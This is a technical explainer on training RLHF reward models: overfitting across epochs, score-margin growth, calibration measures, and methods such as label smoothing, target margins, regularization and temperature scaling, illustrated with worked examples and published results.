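*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports in a footnote that InstructGPT's reward model tended to overfit after a single epoch. At first, all the comparisons were shuffled into one dataset, and even one epoch caused overfitting. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons, so a single pass could use the same text for eight separate updates.

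The labels also overlap, because all 36 comparisons come from one person's ranking. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. An unusual judgment about one response can therefore affect up to eight labels, which count as separate evidence in a shuffled dataset.

Keeping each prompt's comparisons together in a single update stopped the model from overfitting in the first epoch and improved validation accuracy and loss a lot. Training also took less compute, because the network processed each response once instead of once for every comparison it appeared in.

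The same team saw overfitting as a problem for the reward model, but they accepted a rising validation loss in the language model itself. When they trained the language model to imitate answers written by people, before any reinforcement learning, its validation loss started to rise after one epoch. They still trained it for 16 epochs, because longer training improved both its reward model scores and the ratings people gave it. A rising validation loss therefore doesn't prove that a model has become worse at its task, as Soudry and colleagues also found with images.

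Meta also trained the reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots for one epoch, because training for longer had led to overfitting in earlier experiments, according to the company's report *Llama 2* (2023). Meta had collected more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own and combined them with public datasets. With that much data, a model can train on a great many comparisons before repeating any.

One epoch is not always the best choice. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how response length affects RLHF, trained its reward models until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. It also ran some training for five epochs to study how the training developed, and even then accuracy had not fallen significantly, though accuracy alone would not show whether the margins had grown.

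The training method also affects how soon a reward model overfits. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), reward models trained with LoRA on as many as 400,000 pairs reached their lowest validation loss in the second epoch and did not improve in a third. For full training, which is more prone to overfitting, the researchers used only one epoch. Verhoeven and colleagues also used LoRA, but their models performed best after the first epoch, possibly in part because their datasets were much smaller.

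More recent work gives little reason to train longer. The main experiments in *When Distance Distracts* (2025) used one epoch, and Verhoeven and colleagues (2026) used three epochs in order to study memorization.

The number of epochs only roughly indicates how far training can widen the margins. In the growth formula, t is the learning rate times the number of steps, so doubling the learning rate has about the same effect on a pair as training on it twice. Meta used a maximum learning rate of 0.000005 for its largest Llama 2 reward model and 0.00001 for the others, and lowered each rate to a tenth of its maximum by the end of the epoch. A single epoch at a much higher rate could widen the margins more than two epochs at Meta's settings.

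## What do wider margins do to calibration?

Wider margins improve calibration while a model's win probabilities are too close to 50 percent, and harm it once those probabilities are more extreme than the rates at which people prefer one response to the other. Ranking accuracy can stay the same in both cases.

### Measuring calibration on pairs

To measure calibration, researchers group predictions with similar probabilities into bins (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). A reliability diagram plots the share of predictions in each bin that came true against their average predicted probability. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

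The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs, grouped by the win probability of the response that the model scores higher:

| Average win probability | Pairs | People preferred this response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 58% | 2 points |
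| 75% | 300 | 70% | 5 points |
| 95% | 400 | 83% | 12 points |

The ECE is 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.9 percentage points. This model is overconfident in every bin, and most overconfident where its margins are widest.

Preference datasets often list the chosen response first, which can distort the calibration measurement. Suppose a calibrated model scores the two responses 1 point apart in each of 100 pairs. In 73 pairs, the chosen response has the higher score and a predicted win probability of 73 percent. In the other 27, it has the lower score and a predicted win probability of 27 percent. The chosen response wins every pair by definition, so its measured win rate is 100 percent in both groups. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 39 percentage points, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

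*RewardUQ* avoids this by counting every pair in both orders. If the model gives the chosen response a 73 percent chance of winning, the pair counts as a win at 73 percent and as a loss at 27 percent. The group at 73 percent now contains 73 wins and 27 losses, as it should. The diagram becomes symmetric about its centre. An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal, and an underconfident model's curve is S-shaped. Bai and colleagues plot how often people prefer the higher-scored response, which gives the upper half of the same diagram. The lower half is its mirror image and adds no information.

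Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For a group of pairs with predicted probability p and observed share f, it equals

(p − f)² + f · (1 − f).

The term (p − f)² measures miscalibration, and the rest of the Brier score comes from disagreement in the labels. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on reward models that score individual reasoning steps, notes that the Brier score therefore usually stays above zero even under perfect calibration. It also warns that the ECE can make a model look better than it is if the model predicts the same average every time. On pairs, a model that gives all responses the same score is useless, but it predicts 50 percent everywhere and has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score of 0.25 and its loss of 0.693 show that it has learned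 nothing.

ECE and the Brier score can also rank models differently. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested five methods of learning a reward for a simulated walking robot from 60 comparisons. Their own method had the lowest ECE, but an ensemble of separately trained models had a lower Brier score.

### A 73 percent preference at different margins

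Suppose that in every pair of a test set, 73 percent of people prefer one response to the other, that each test label comes from one person, and that the model always scores the more popular response higher. The model's accuracy is 73 percent at any positive margin, but the other measures depend on the margin's size.

| Score margin | Win probability | ECE | Expected loss | Brier score | Accuracy |
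|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 20.5 points | 0.671 | 0.239 | 73% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.1 points | 0.583 | 0.197 | 73% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.1 points | 0.667 | 0.220 | 73% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22.3 points | 0.859 | 0.247 | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 26.8 points | 1.622 | 0.269 | 73% |

At a margin of 1 the model is calibrated. At a margin of 3 it predicts 95 percent, and its logarithmic loss is 0.86, worse than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 50 percent. Its Brier score is still slightly better than that model's, because a squared error can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic loss of a confident mistake has no upper limit. The ECE is also limited, because the model here can't be overconfident by more than 27 points however wide the margins become, but each further point of margin adds about 0.27 to the expected logarithmic loss.

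Widening the margin from 1 to 3 lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.049 on the 73 percent of labels that agree with the model, and raises it from 1.313 to 3.049 on the 27 percent that disagree. Averaged over all pairs, the first change lowers the loss by 0.19 and the second raises it by 0.47. Held-out loss can therefore rise while accuracy stays flat, because the wider margin leaves every pair in the same order but greatly increases the loss on pairs the model already had wrong.

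Early in training, a model is underconfident. It may already order most pairs correctly, but with margins so small that all its win probabilities are close to 50 percent. Widening the margins towards 1 lowers the held-out loss, but widening them further raises it. Repeated training labels keep widening the margins, so the training loss keeps falling past that point and can't be used to detect when the held-out loss starts to rise.

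The growth formula for a pair with one repeated label gives a rough estimate of how much training it takes to widen a margin. A margin of 1 takes 2.7 units of training, and a margin of 3 takes 22.1. If margins on new pairs grew at the same rate, a model that was calibrated at a margin of 1 would predict 95 percent after about eight times as much training. Its loss would already be worse than guessing after less than four times as much. Margins on new pairs probably grow more slowly, since the model isn't trained on their labels.

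### The precedent in image classification

Researchers first studied this pattern closely in image classifiers. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two classes. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the larger networks of the time were no longer well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

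In their training curves for a 110-layer network, the test loss and the test error both fell immediately when the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 250. The test loss then rose again, while the test error kept falling, from 29 to 27 percent. The network's probabilities were overfitting even as it got better at picking the right class. Soudry and colleagues saw much the same on CIFAR-10.

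The explanation Guo and colleagues give for rising confidence also explains why margins grow on separable data. They also found larger calibration errors in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They don't claim that any of these factors causes the miscalibration. Calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the setting that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone would use too little weight decay for the best calibration.

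The loss in these experiments was a proper scoring rule, like the pairwise ranking loss. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), such losses can still produce poorly calibrated models because of overfitting, or because no setting of the model's parameters fits the true probabilities (model mismatch).

### Reward models after one epoch and after several

In the best-known test of reward model calibration, Bai and colleagues held out 35 percent of their data, instead of the usual 5 percent, to get better statistics. A model trained and tested only on helpfulness comparisons was well calibrated. A model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. People preferred the higher-scored response a little more often than the margin implied, so the model's margins were, if anything, too narrow.

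Bai and colleagues typically trained their reward models for a single epoch, so the result does not cover longer training. It is also weak evidence about other kinds of text. When they tested the models on comparisons written by hand to probe helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the models were confidently wrong on three of them. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response the assistant admits that it doesn't know, and in the other it gives a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent one. Part of the failure may be because people wrote that response, while the training data contained only responses from language models.

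According to the paper, its models also became less calibrated at higher scores. Among pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as the researchers raised the threshold. This drop alone would not show miscalibration, because two good responses tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model should be less sure when scores are close.

Measuring a reward model's calibration after each epoch would show how quickly further training makes its probabilities less reliable, but published measurements of this kind seem to be extremely rare, if they exist at all. Studies of longer training usually report other measures. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) plots validation loss over five epochs for small models with 44 million parameters. *RewardBench 2* compares reward models trained for one, two and three epochs, because several recent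 projects had reported strong results with two or more, but its benchmark scores only which response a model ranks highest. *A Long Way to Go* reports accuracy for its runs of five epochs.

The indirect evidence suggests that wider margins make reward models overconfident. After about two epochs, the reward model of Wang and colleagues gave most validation pairs win probabilities close to 0 or 1, which would be calibrated only if it agreed with nearly every validation label. These labels are too divided for any model to do that. Verhoeven and colleagues saw validation loss rise after the first epoch while accuracy fell only slightly. This is also consistent with wider margins on pairs that the models already had wrong, although the loss alone can't prove it.

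Accuracy often stays flat when a reward model is trained for longer, but not always. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, describes a catastrophic collapse in the performance of the company's reward models on a second pass over the same data. The team attributes the collapse to memorisation and switched to training in two stages.

### Matching people or matching a benchmark

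Studies of calibration compare win probabilities with either people's choices or an answer key. Bai and colleagues used the choices of individual crowdworkers, so a calibrated model in their sense predicts how often people prefer a response. Benchmarks such as RewardBench fix one answer in advance as the right one, so a calibrated model predicts how often its own pick is correct.

A model can be calibrated in one sense and badly miscalibrated in the other. Suppose again that in every pair, 73 percent of people prefer the same response, and that a benchmark counts the majority's choice as correct.

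| Score margin | Win probability | Compared with people's choices | Compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | calibrated | 27 points underconfident |
| 6 | 99.8% | 27 points overconfident | almost calibrated |

After the margins widen from 1 to 6, the model's predicted probabilities match the benchmark's labels but no longer match how often people prefer each response. The labels and people's preferences differ little on questions like the apple problem, where almost everyone who checks the arithmetic will prefer the correct answer. They differ much more on questions of taste, such as how long a reply should be.

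Halpern and colleagues want the share of their reward functions that favor a response to match the share of people who do, which Thies and colleagues call pairwise calibration. If 73 percent of annotators prefer a response, about 73 percent of the functions should score it higher. With eight equally weighted functions, the closest possible share is six of eight, or 75 percent.

Predicting how people split on each pair is harder than producing a good reliability diagram. Suppose half the pairs in a test set split people 96 to 4, and the other half split them evenly. A model that gives every pair a win probability of 73 percent has an ECE of zero, because the two halves average out to 73 percent, yet it is wrong by 23 points on each pair. These errors do raise the loss, which is 0.583 for this model and would be 0.431 for a model that predicted every split correctly.

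This averaging might help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Bai and colleagues found good calibration when they grouped pairs by margin, while Zhang and colleagues found that reward models gave nearly the same margins to pairs on which people disagreed as to pairs on which they agreed. The same model could show both results. The two teams also used different models and data, so the averaging may not be the whole explanation.

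### Calibration on benchmarks

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on *RewardBench 2*, where each question has four responses, one of which is the best. They left out the benchmark's category of ties, which has no single best response. They turned the four scores into probabilities with the formula that Ziegler and colleagues had used for choices among four texts. Models with a low calibration error also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strong, though some models did better on one measure than on the other.

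Part of that correlation probably follows from how calibration error is calculated. If the model gives every response a probability of being best that is close to either 0 or 100 percent, the calibration error depends only on how often the model is wrong, so it falls as accuracy rises. A model that is right 95 percent of the time can't be overconfident by more than five percentage points on average, whatever its margins. A low calibration error on a benchmark may therefore reflect high accuracy more than well-chosen margins.

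The link with calibration was strongest in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and weakest in maths and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance come in degrees, and that a model's confidence can vary accordingly. In maths, one small slip makes the whole answer wrong, even if the response looks nearly perfect.

*RewardUQ* reports calibration errors below 10 points on RewardBench for reward models built on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers rejected training settings with an expected calibration error (ECE) above 5 points on validation data, so a reward model tuned only for accuracy might do worse. Most of the smaller models' win probabilities were near 50 percent, and the few confident ones were slightly too confident. Larger models brought diminishing gains on the paper's combined measure of accuracy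 and confidence. *RewardUQ* attributes this to greater overconfidence, which is similar to the pattern in image classifiers.

Some newer designs avoid giving each response a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a model that assigns each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for it is higher than one drawn for the other. On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter version had a calibration error of 10.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent for a Qwen language model of the same size. Extra training with labels for bad, normal and good responses concentrates the probability on the matching third of the scale. This lowered the error to 5.2 percent.

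These errors concern the probabilities of the three quality levels, checked against labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. We can't compare them with the other figures, which are errors in win probabilities. The paper calls the scores of Bradley-Terry models uncalibrated, but none of the models in its calibration results is identified as a Bradley-Terry model.

*WildReward* (2026), a set of reward models trained on real users' conversations with chatbots, reached an ECE below 3 percent on RM-Bench. The researchers used half of the test data to fit two constants for converting scores to probabilities, and measured the error on the other half. Even without this fit, the score differences were informative, since keeping only the predictions with a difference above 0.2, about half of them, raised accuracy to 87 percent.

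### When the training objective itself distorts probabilities

Bradley-Terry training can damage probabilities for reasons other than long training. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that predicts an action's possible outcomes and their probabilities. In their task, a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past an object it should not touch. There were 12 possible outcomes, and the researchers computed their true frequencies by running through 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. The model's estimates of accident risk were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

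The model was then trained further on comparisons in which a judge saw two possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what had actually happened. The loss used the logarithm of each outcome's probability as its score. After this training, the model gave 33 to 43 percentage points more probability to outcomes that never occurred in the given situation. It still identified the most likely outcome about as often as before and largely kept the order of situations by risk. But the old rule of rejecting any push with an accident risk above 23 percent now led it to wrongly reject pushes in 13 percent of the situations, up from 1.7 percent. Choosing a new threshold fixed this, but that requires the true frequencies.

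An example shows where the misplaced probability comes from. Suppose a cube ends up on the left in half of cases and on the right in the other half, never in the middle. The judge prefers "left" to "middle" when the cube ends up on the left, and "middle" to "left" when it ends up on the right, because "middle" is then closer to the truth. So "middle" wins half of its comparisons with "left" and, by symmetry, half of those with "right". "Left" and "right" also split their comparisons evenly. The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore lowest when all three answers have equal scores, which gives "middle" a probability of one third.

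More comparisons can't correct this, because the loss has its minimum at the wrong probabilities. Shi and colleagues computed that minimum before training and found that it put 37.9 points on outcomes that never occur. With only 16 comparisons per situation, the trained model already put 33.1 points on them. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule left at most 1.4 points on such outcomes. A control run that continued training on the model's own predictions also left at most 1.4 points, which rules out extra training as the cause.

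The overconfidence that comes with wide margins concentrates predictions on one outcome, whereas this distortion spread them over more outcomes. In the cube example, the fitted model is perfectly calibrated about the comparisons, since each outcome wins half of them. The error comes from using a model of how often an outcome wins comparisons to predict how often it happens.

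## How can the size of the margins be controlled?

Developers can soften the labels, change the loss, penalize large scores or rescale the scores after training. Softer labels give a pair a finite best margin, even if the model trains on the same label indefinitely. Adding a target margin to the loss, meaning a minimum gap between the two scores, pushes the scores further apart. Dividing all scores by the same positive number after training corrects the average confidence without changing their order.

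### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the hard labels of 1 and 0 with 1 − α and α, where α is a small number that the developer picks in advance. The loss for one pair becomes

−(1 − α) · log σ(Δ) − α · log σ(−Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + α · Δ.

The added term α · Δ grows steadily with the margin while the first term flattens out, so the total now has a lowest point. Its slope is σ(Δ) − (1 − α), which is zero at

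best Δ = ln((1 − α) / α).

With α = 0.1, a common choice, this is ln 9, or about 2.2. A repeated label still widens a margin below 2.2 but narrows one above it.

Smoothing's cap on the margin limits the loss on new pairs when a model memorizes its training labels. Suppose that 73 percent of people prefer one response in every pair, and that the model scores new pairs as confidently as its training pairs. With smoothing, it predicts 90 percent, which is 17 percentage points too high, and its expected loss is 0.70, about the same as if it predicted 50 percent for every pair. Without smoothing, the margin could reach 6, which would raise the expected loss to 1.62.

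When data is plentiful, label smoothing makes a reward model's score margins too small. Smoothing applies to the labels favoring either response, so if the true share favoring one response is 73 percent, the smoothed share is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or 68.4 percent. This lowers the margin that minimizes the loss from 0.99 to 0.77.

| True share | Best margin without smoothing | Best margin, α = 0.1 | Predicted share, α = 0.1 |
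|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 54% |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.77 | 68% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 89% |

No single α suits both memorized pairs and plentiful data. Setting α to 0.27 would cap memorized margins at about 1, the correct margin for a 73 percent preference. But with plentiful data, the same α would reduce the margin that minimizes the loss for that preference from about 1 to 0.43.

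Smoothing never reverses the best order of a single pair, because the smoothed share is above one half whenever the true share is. But it can make the shares for several pairs inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. If 90 percent of people prefer A to B and 90 percent prefer B to C, the model predicts that 98.8 percent prefer A to C. Smoothing changes these shares to 82, 82 and 89 percent. No three scores can produce them, since 82 percent for both A over B and B over C implies 95 percent for A over C. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores put A 1.28 above B and B 1.28 above C, which predicts shares of 78, 78 and 93 percent.

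### Iterative data smoothing

Label smoothing softens every label equally. The method that Zhu and colleagues propose, iterative data smoothing, softens each one according to what the model has learned from the rest of the data. It has four steps:

1. Train for one epoch on the hard labels.
2. Compute the model's win probability σ(Δ) for every training pair.
3. Replace each label with (1 − β) · old label + β · σ(Δ).
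4. Train for another epoch on the new labels, and go back to step 2.

In the experiments with language models, β was 0.7. A pair with a margin of 0.5 after the first epoch has a win probability of 0.62. Its label drops from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.62, or 0.74, and its best margin drops from infinity to 1.0. If the second epoch raises the margin to 0.8, the label drops again to 0.70 and the best margin to 0.87. The actual margin and the best margin approach each other, and the actual margin stops growing.

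If training on similar pairs has led the model to score the chosen response 1 point below the rejected one, the label falls to 0.49 after one update and to 0.33 after two, so it now favors the rejected response. This helps if the annotator made a mistake, but does harm if the model is wrong. A model that cannot distinguish the two prime-factor programs, whose hidden states are nearly identical, would pull a correct label towards one half.

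For a single pair we can calculate where the process ends. Let c be the average label, k the speed at which training moves the margin, and β the speed at which the labels change. Treating both as continuous gives

dΔ/dt = k · (c − σ(Δ)) and dc/dt = β · (σ(Δ) − c).

The sum Δ/k + c/β therefore stays constant. If the margin starts at zero and a share p of the labels favors the first response, everything comes to rest when

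σ(Δ) + (β/k) · Δ = p.

| β/k | Final margin, one repeated label | Final margin, labels split 73 to 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The speed k rises with the number of times a pair is compared. The margin of a frequently compared pair (top row) therefore ends up close to its true value, while that of a rarely compared pair (bottom row) stays near zero, which protects against the single wrong label in the three-option example. The same equation gives the minimum of the ordinary loss plus a penalty of (β/2k) · Δ², so in this simple case the method acts like a penalty on wide margins that weakens as the number of comparisons grows.

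Zhu and colleagues are more pessimistic about very long runs. They prove that all margins are zero at the method's only resting point, so the method works only if the labels change slowly enough for training to stop before reaching it. In their proof, however, the labels of comparisons that the first response lost move away from the model's prediction. In the algorithm as stated, every label moves towards that prediction, and training can come to rest at any margin, as in the table. They also describe a variant that keeps the hard labels and gives uncertain pairs less weight. In theory it can converge to the true scores, but in preliminary experiments it did worse and overfitted.

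For the main experiments, the researchers relabeled the dialogue data of Bai and colleagues with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, so that they knew the true preferences. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the ordinary loss, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs. With iterative data smoothing, the held-out loss kept falling until it leveled off. Because the loss is a proper scoring rule, this suggests better probabilities, although the researchers did not report calibration error. Part of the stability may come from the fact that, at the end of each epoch, they went back to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which would by itself keep the loss from rising far.

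They also trained small language models against both kinds of reward model. As measured by the 6-billion-parameter model, the language model trained on ordinary scores began to get worse after a few thousand steps, while the other kept improving. On Reddit summaries, the two reward models had similar loss and accuracy, but the language models trained against them still differed clearly.

### Target margins inside the sigmoid

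Many annotators record how much better the chosen response is. *Llama 2* feeds this information into training by subtracting a target margin m from the score margin:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m).

If the loss subtracts a constant m = 1 from the score margin, a pair must have a margin of 1 to reach the loss it would otherwise have at zero. When the same response in a pair is always labelled as preferred, the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows, and long training leaves the margin about m wider than it would be without the constant.

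When people disagree, the effect depends on where m comes from. If it always favors the same response, for example because it comes from a separate quality rating, the best margin rises by exactly m. For a 73 percent preference and m = 1, it goes from 0.99 to 1.99. In *Llama 2*, m favors whichever response the annotator chose. People who prefer the second response then demand a gap in the other direction, and the demands partly cancel. If m is the same for everyone, the best margins are:

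| Share preferring the first response | No target margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 1.64 | 3.54 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

The order stays right, but the sigmoid of the score margin overstates confidence. For the 73 percent preference, it gives 84 percent with m = 1 and 97 percent with m = 3. Subtracting m again before taking the sigmoid does not generally fix this, because nobody has rated the new pairs, so their m is unknown.

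Meta's annotators used four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. For these grades, Meta tried small target margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table gives the percent accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test set.

| Annotator's grade | No target | Small targets | Large targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
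| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The average gain is half a point at most, and chance may explain some of it. Target margins had a clearer effect on the scores, splitting them into two clusters, one high and one low. Larger targets split them more strongly. This fits the calculation above, where a target of 3 raises the margin for even a 55 to 45 split to 1.55. Meta took the clusters as a reason to invest in calibration. In the same report, Meta calls its reward models well calibrated, but by this it means that average scores rose with people's quality ratings on a seven-point scale, which does not test win probabilities.

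Meta dropped the margin term in its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. In the Llama 2 data, as the chatbots improved, annotators rated one response significantly better in fewer pairs and negligibly better in many more. The negligibly better pairs have a target margin of zero, which may be why the term helped less. Lambert observes that using preference strength in training has not become standard practice.

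Target margins can also come from a model. Wang and colleagues based them on the preference strength estimated by their ten reward models. On the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, a target margin alone helped only slightly, since the gaps were already large. Soft labels also helped on these pairs, and combining them with the target margin worked particularly well. Across the whole dataset, adding the target margin improved performance.

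A squared loss sets an exact target for the margin instead of a minimum. Liu and colleagues included one among the alternatives they tested for Skywork's reward models. In its simplest form, (Δ − m)², the loss leads to a margin of exactly m if every label for a pair favors the same response, and to (2p − 1) · m if a share p of the labels favors it. With m = 1, a 73 percent preference gives a margin of 0.46. Applying the sigmoid to that margin gives 61 percent, but solving the formula above for p gives the correct 73 percent.

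### Weights outside the logarithm

The strength of a preference can also multiply the loss, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues:

loss = −m · log σ(Δ).

A pair with m = 3 now counts as much as three pairs with m = 1. At a margin of −1, its loss is 3.94 instead of 1.31, and its gradient is three times as large. As with the weights that *When Distance Distracts* uses in NormBT, the best margin does not change if both camps have the same weight.

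The best margin does change if the weight depends on which response won. Suppose that 40 percent of people find the first response much better, with a weight of 3, and 60 percent find the second slightly better, with a weight of 1. The first response then has a weighted share of

3 × 0.4 / (3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6) = 0.67,

and the loss is lowest when it scores 0.69 above the second, although most people prefer the second. A developer who cares about strong feelings may want this result. The sigmoid of the margin, however, no longer predicts how often people choose each response. Target margins inside the sigmoid can reverse the order in the same way.

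Weights also do little to stop margins from growing. With one repeated label, a weight of 3 has the same effect on the margin as tripling the learning rate. Late in training, this weight adds about ln 3, or 1.1, to the margin, whereas a target margin of 3 adds about 3.

### Do smoothing and target margins improve the ordering?

*When Distance Distracts* also compares all three changes with the ordinary loss in its one-epoch runs on Unified-Feedback. It sets m to the difference between the two responses' ratings and α to 0.1. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each method. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent.

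| Loss | Gemma, reasoning | Gemma, average | Llama, reasoning | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 75.2 |
| Target margin inside the sigmoid | 73.0 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 74.2 |
| Weight outside the logarithm | 78.1 | 72.5 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Label smoothing | 72.3 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.4 |

None of the changes raised the average for both models. The weight improved reasoning for both, but it lowered accuracy on the benchmark's hard chat pairs by 2 points for Gemma and 4 for Llama. Most of the differences in the averages are around a point or less, and with only one run per setting, they could be due to chance.

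The paper suggests that target margins made the models overfit noisy ratings. It explains the label smoothing results by the gradient. As long as a pair's margin is below the cap, smoothing reduces the size of its gradient by α, from 0.5 to 0.4 at a margin of zero and from 0.27 to 0.17 at a margin of 1. Pairs with close hidden states already get weak updates, so smoothing should hurt them most. Gemma's reasoning score fits this explanation, since it fell by 3.1 points, more than its score in any other category, but Llama's rose slightly, which does not fit.

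The comparison measures only the order of scores, while the main purpose of label smoothing is to restrain confidence. There may also have been little overconfidence to correct after a single epoch. Smoothing might look better after three epochs, but the experiment does not test that.

### Centring the scores and shrinking the margins

Hong and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss that they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization:

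penalty = λ · (average of all scores in the batch)².

This formula centres the scores but does not limit the margins. Two responses with scores of 100 and −100 have an average of zero and so no penalty, despite a margin of 200. Scores of 5.5 and 4.5 have a margin of only 1 but a penalty of 25λ. Subtracting 5 from both removes the penalty without changing the margin. The margins that minimise the loss are therefore the same as under the ordinary loss, and on separable data they are still infinite.

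A penalty shrinks the margins only if it acts on the individual scores or their difference. One such penalty is λ · (r² + s²), where r and s are the two scores. For a given margin Δ, it is smallest when the scores are Δ/2 and −Δ/2, which makes it λ · Δ²/2. The best margin then solves σ(Δ) + λ · Δ = p, the equation from iterative data smoothing with λ in place of β/k. At λ = 0.01, the margin for a repeated label stops growing at 3.36, and the margin for a 73 percent preference is 0.95, close to the ideal.

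Hong and colleagues describe their penalty as a restraint on extreme scores, and they give a gradient proportional to each response's score. That gradient matches a penalty on squared scores, but their formula penalizes the squared batch average, which gives every response in the batch the same gradient. So if the experiments used the formula as written, any effect on the margins must have been indirect. For instance, with random batches the formula also penalizes differences in average score between prompts, though only with a strength of λ divided by the number of pairs in the batch.

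The researchers compared the penalty with two ways of restricting the margin itself. One is the hinge loss, which has a fixed target. The other divides the margin by √(r² + s²) before taking the sigmoid. This ratio can't exceed about 1.41, so no win probability in the loss can exceed about 80 percent. Scores of 1 and −1 give the same ratio as scores of 100 and −100, so the raw scores can still be any size.

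The models were trained on 51,200 pairs labeled by the reward model ArmoRM. The table shows accuracy on new responses to the training prompts, and Kendall's τ on new prompts answered by language models whose responses were not in the training data. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Loss | Llama 3B, accuracy | Llama 3B, τ | Qwen 3B, accuracy | Qwen 3B, τ |
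|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 0.609 | 85.0% | 0.587 |
| Hinge | 84.6% | 0.610 | 84.9% | 0.569 |
| Normalised margin | 81.6% | 0.551 | 82.7% | 0.528 |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | 84.9% | 0.631 | 85.4% | 0.611 |

The sum-to-zero penalty helped most on unfamiliar material, though τ barely changed for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, rounding to 0.557 with and without the penalty. Normalising the margin clearly gave the worst results. A fourth loss, which also pushed every chosen score above zero and every rejected score below it, mostly did worse than the ordinary loss too.

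With an 8-billion-parameter model and Skywork's data, strengthening the penalty by increasing λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style and length are misleading, from 47.9 to 55.7 percent. It also lowered accuracy on easy pairs from 87.4 to 81.9 percent. The overall score stayed at about 70 percent, the same as for Skywork's published model, which used the ordinary loss.

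Hong and colleagues then trained a language model against each of the two 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers. With the penalty, the average answer length fell from 2,180 to 1,337 in the benchmark's length measure, and the length-corrected win rate rose from 8.4 to 9.0 percent. The 7 percent increase reported in the abstract is relative to the starting rate. The drop in length is a much clearer result than the 0.6-point gain in win rate.

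*When Distance Distracts* found no such benefit on RewardBench, where Gemma averaged 72.23 percent with the penalty and 72.25 percent without it. Neither paper measured calibration error for the penalty, so its effect on the win probabilities is unknown.

### Rescaling after training

A developer can also leave training alone and correct the probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides every score margin by one positive number T:

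win probability = σ(Δ / T).

The developer fits T on held-out pairs by minimizing the usual pairwise ranking loss while the network stays fixed. If every pair has a margin of 3 but people prefer the higher-scored response only 73 percent of the time, the best T is 3.0 and the corrected margin is 0.99. The correction doesn't change the order of the responses or the model's accuracy.

The fit needs few labels because it estimates only one number. If the probabilities are meant to predict individual choices, the labels should come from individual people, not majority votes.

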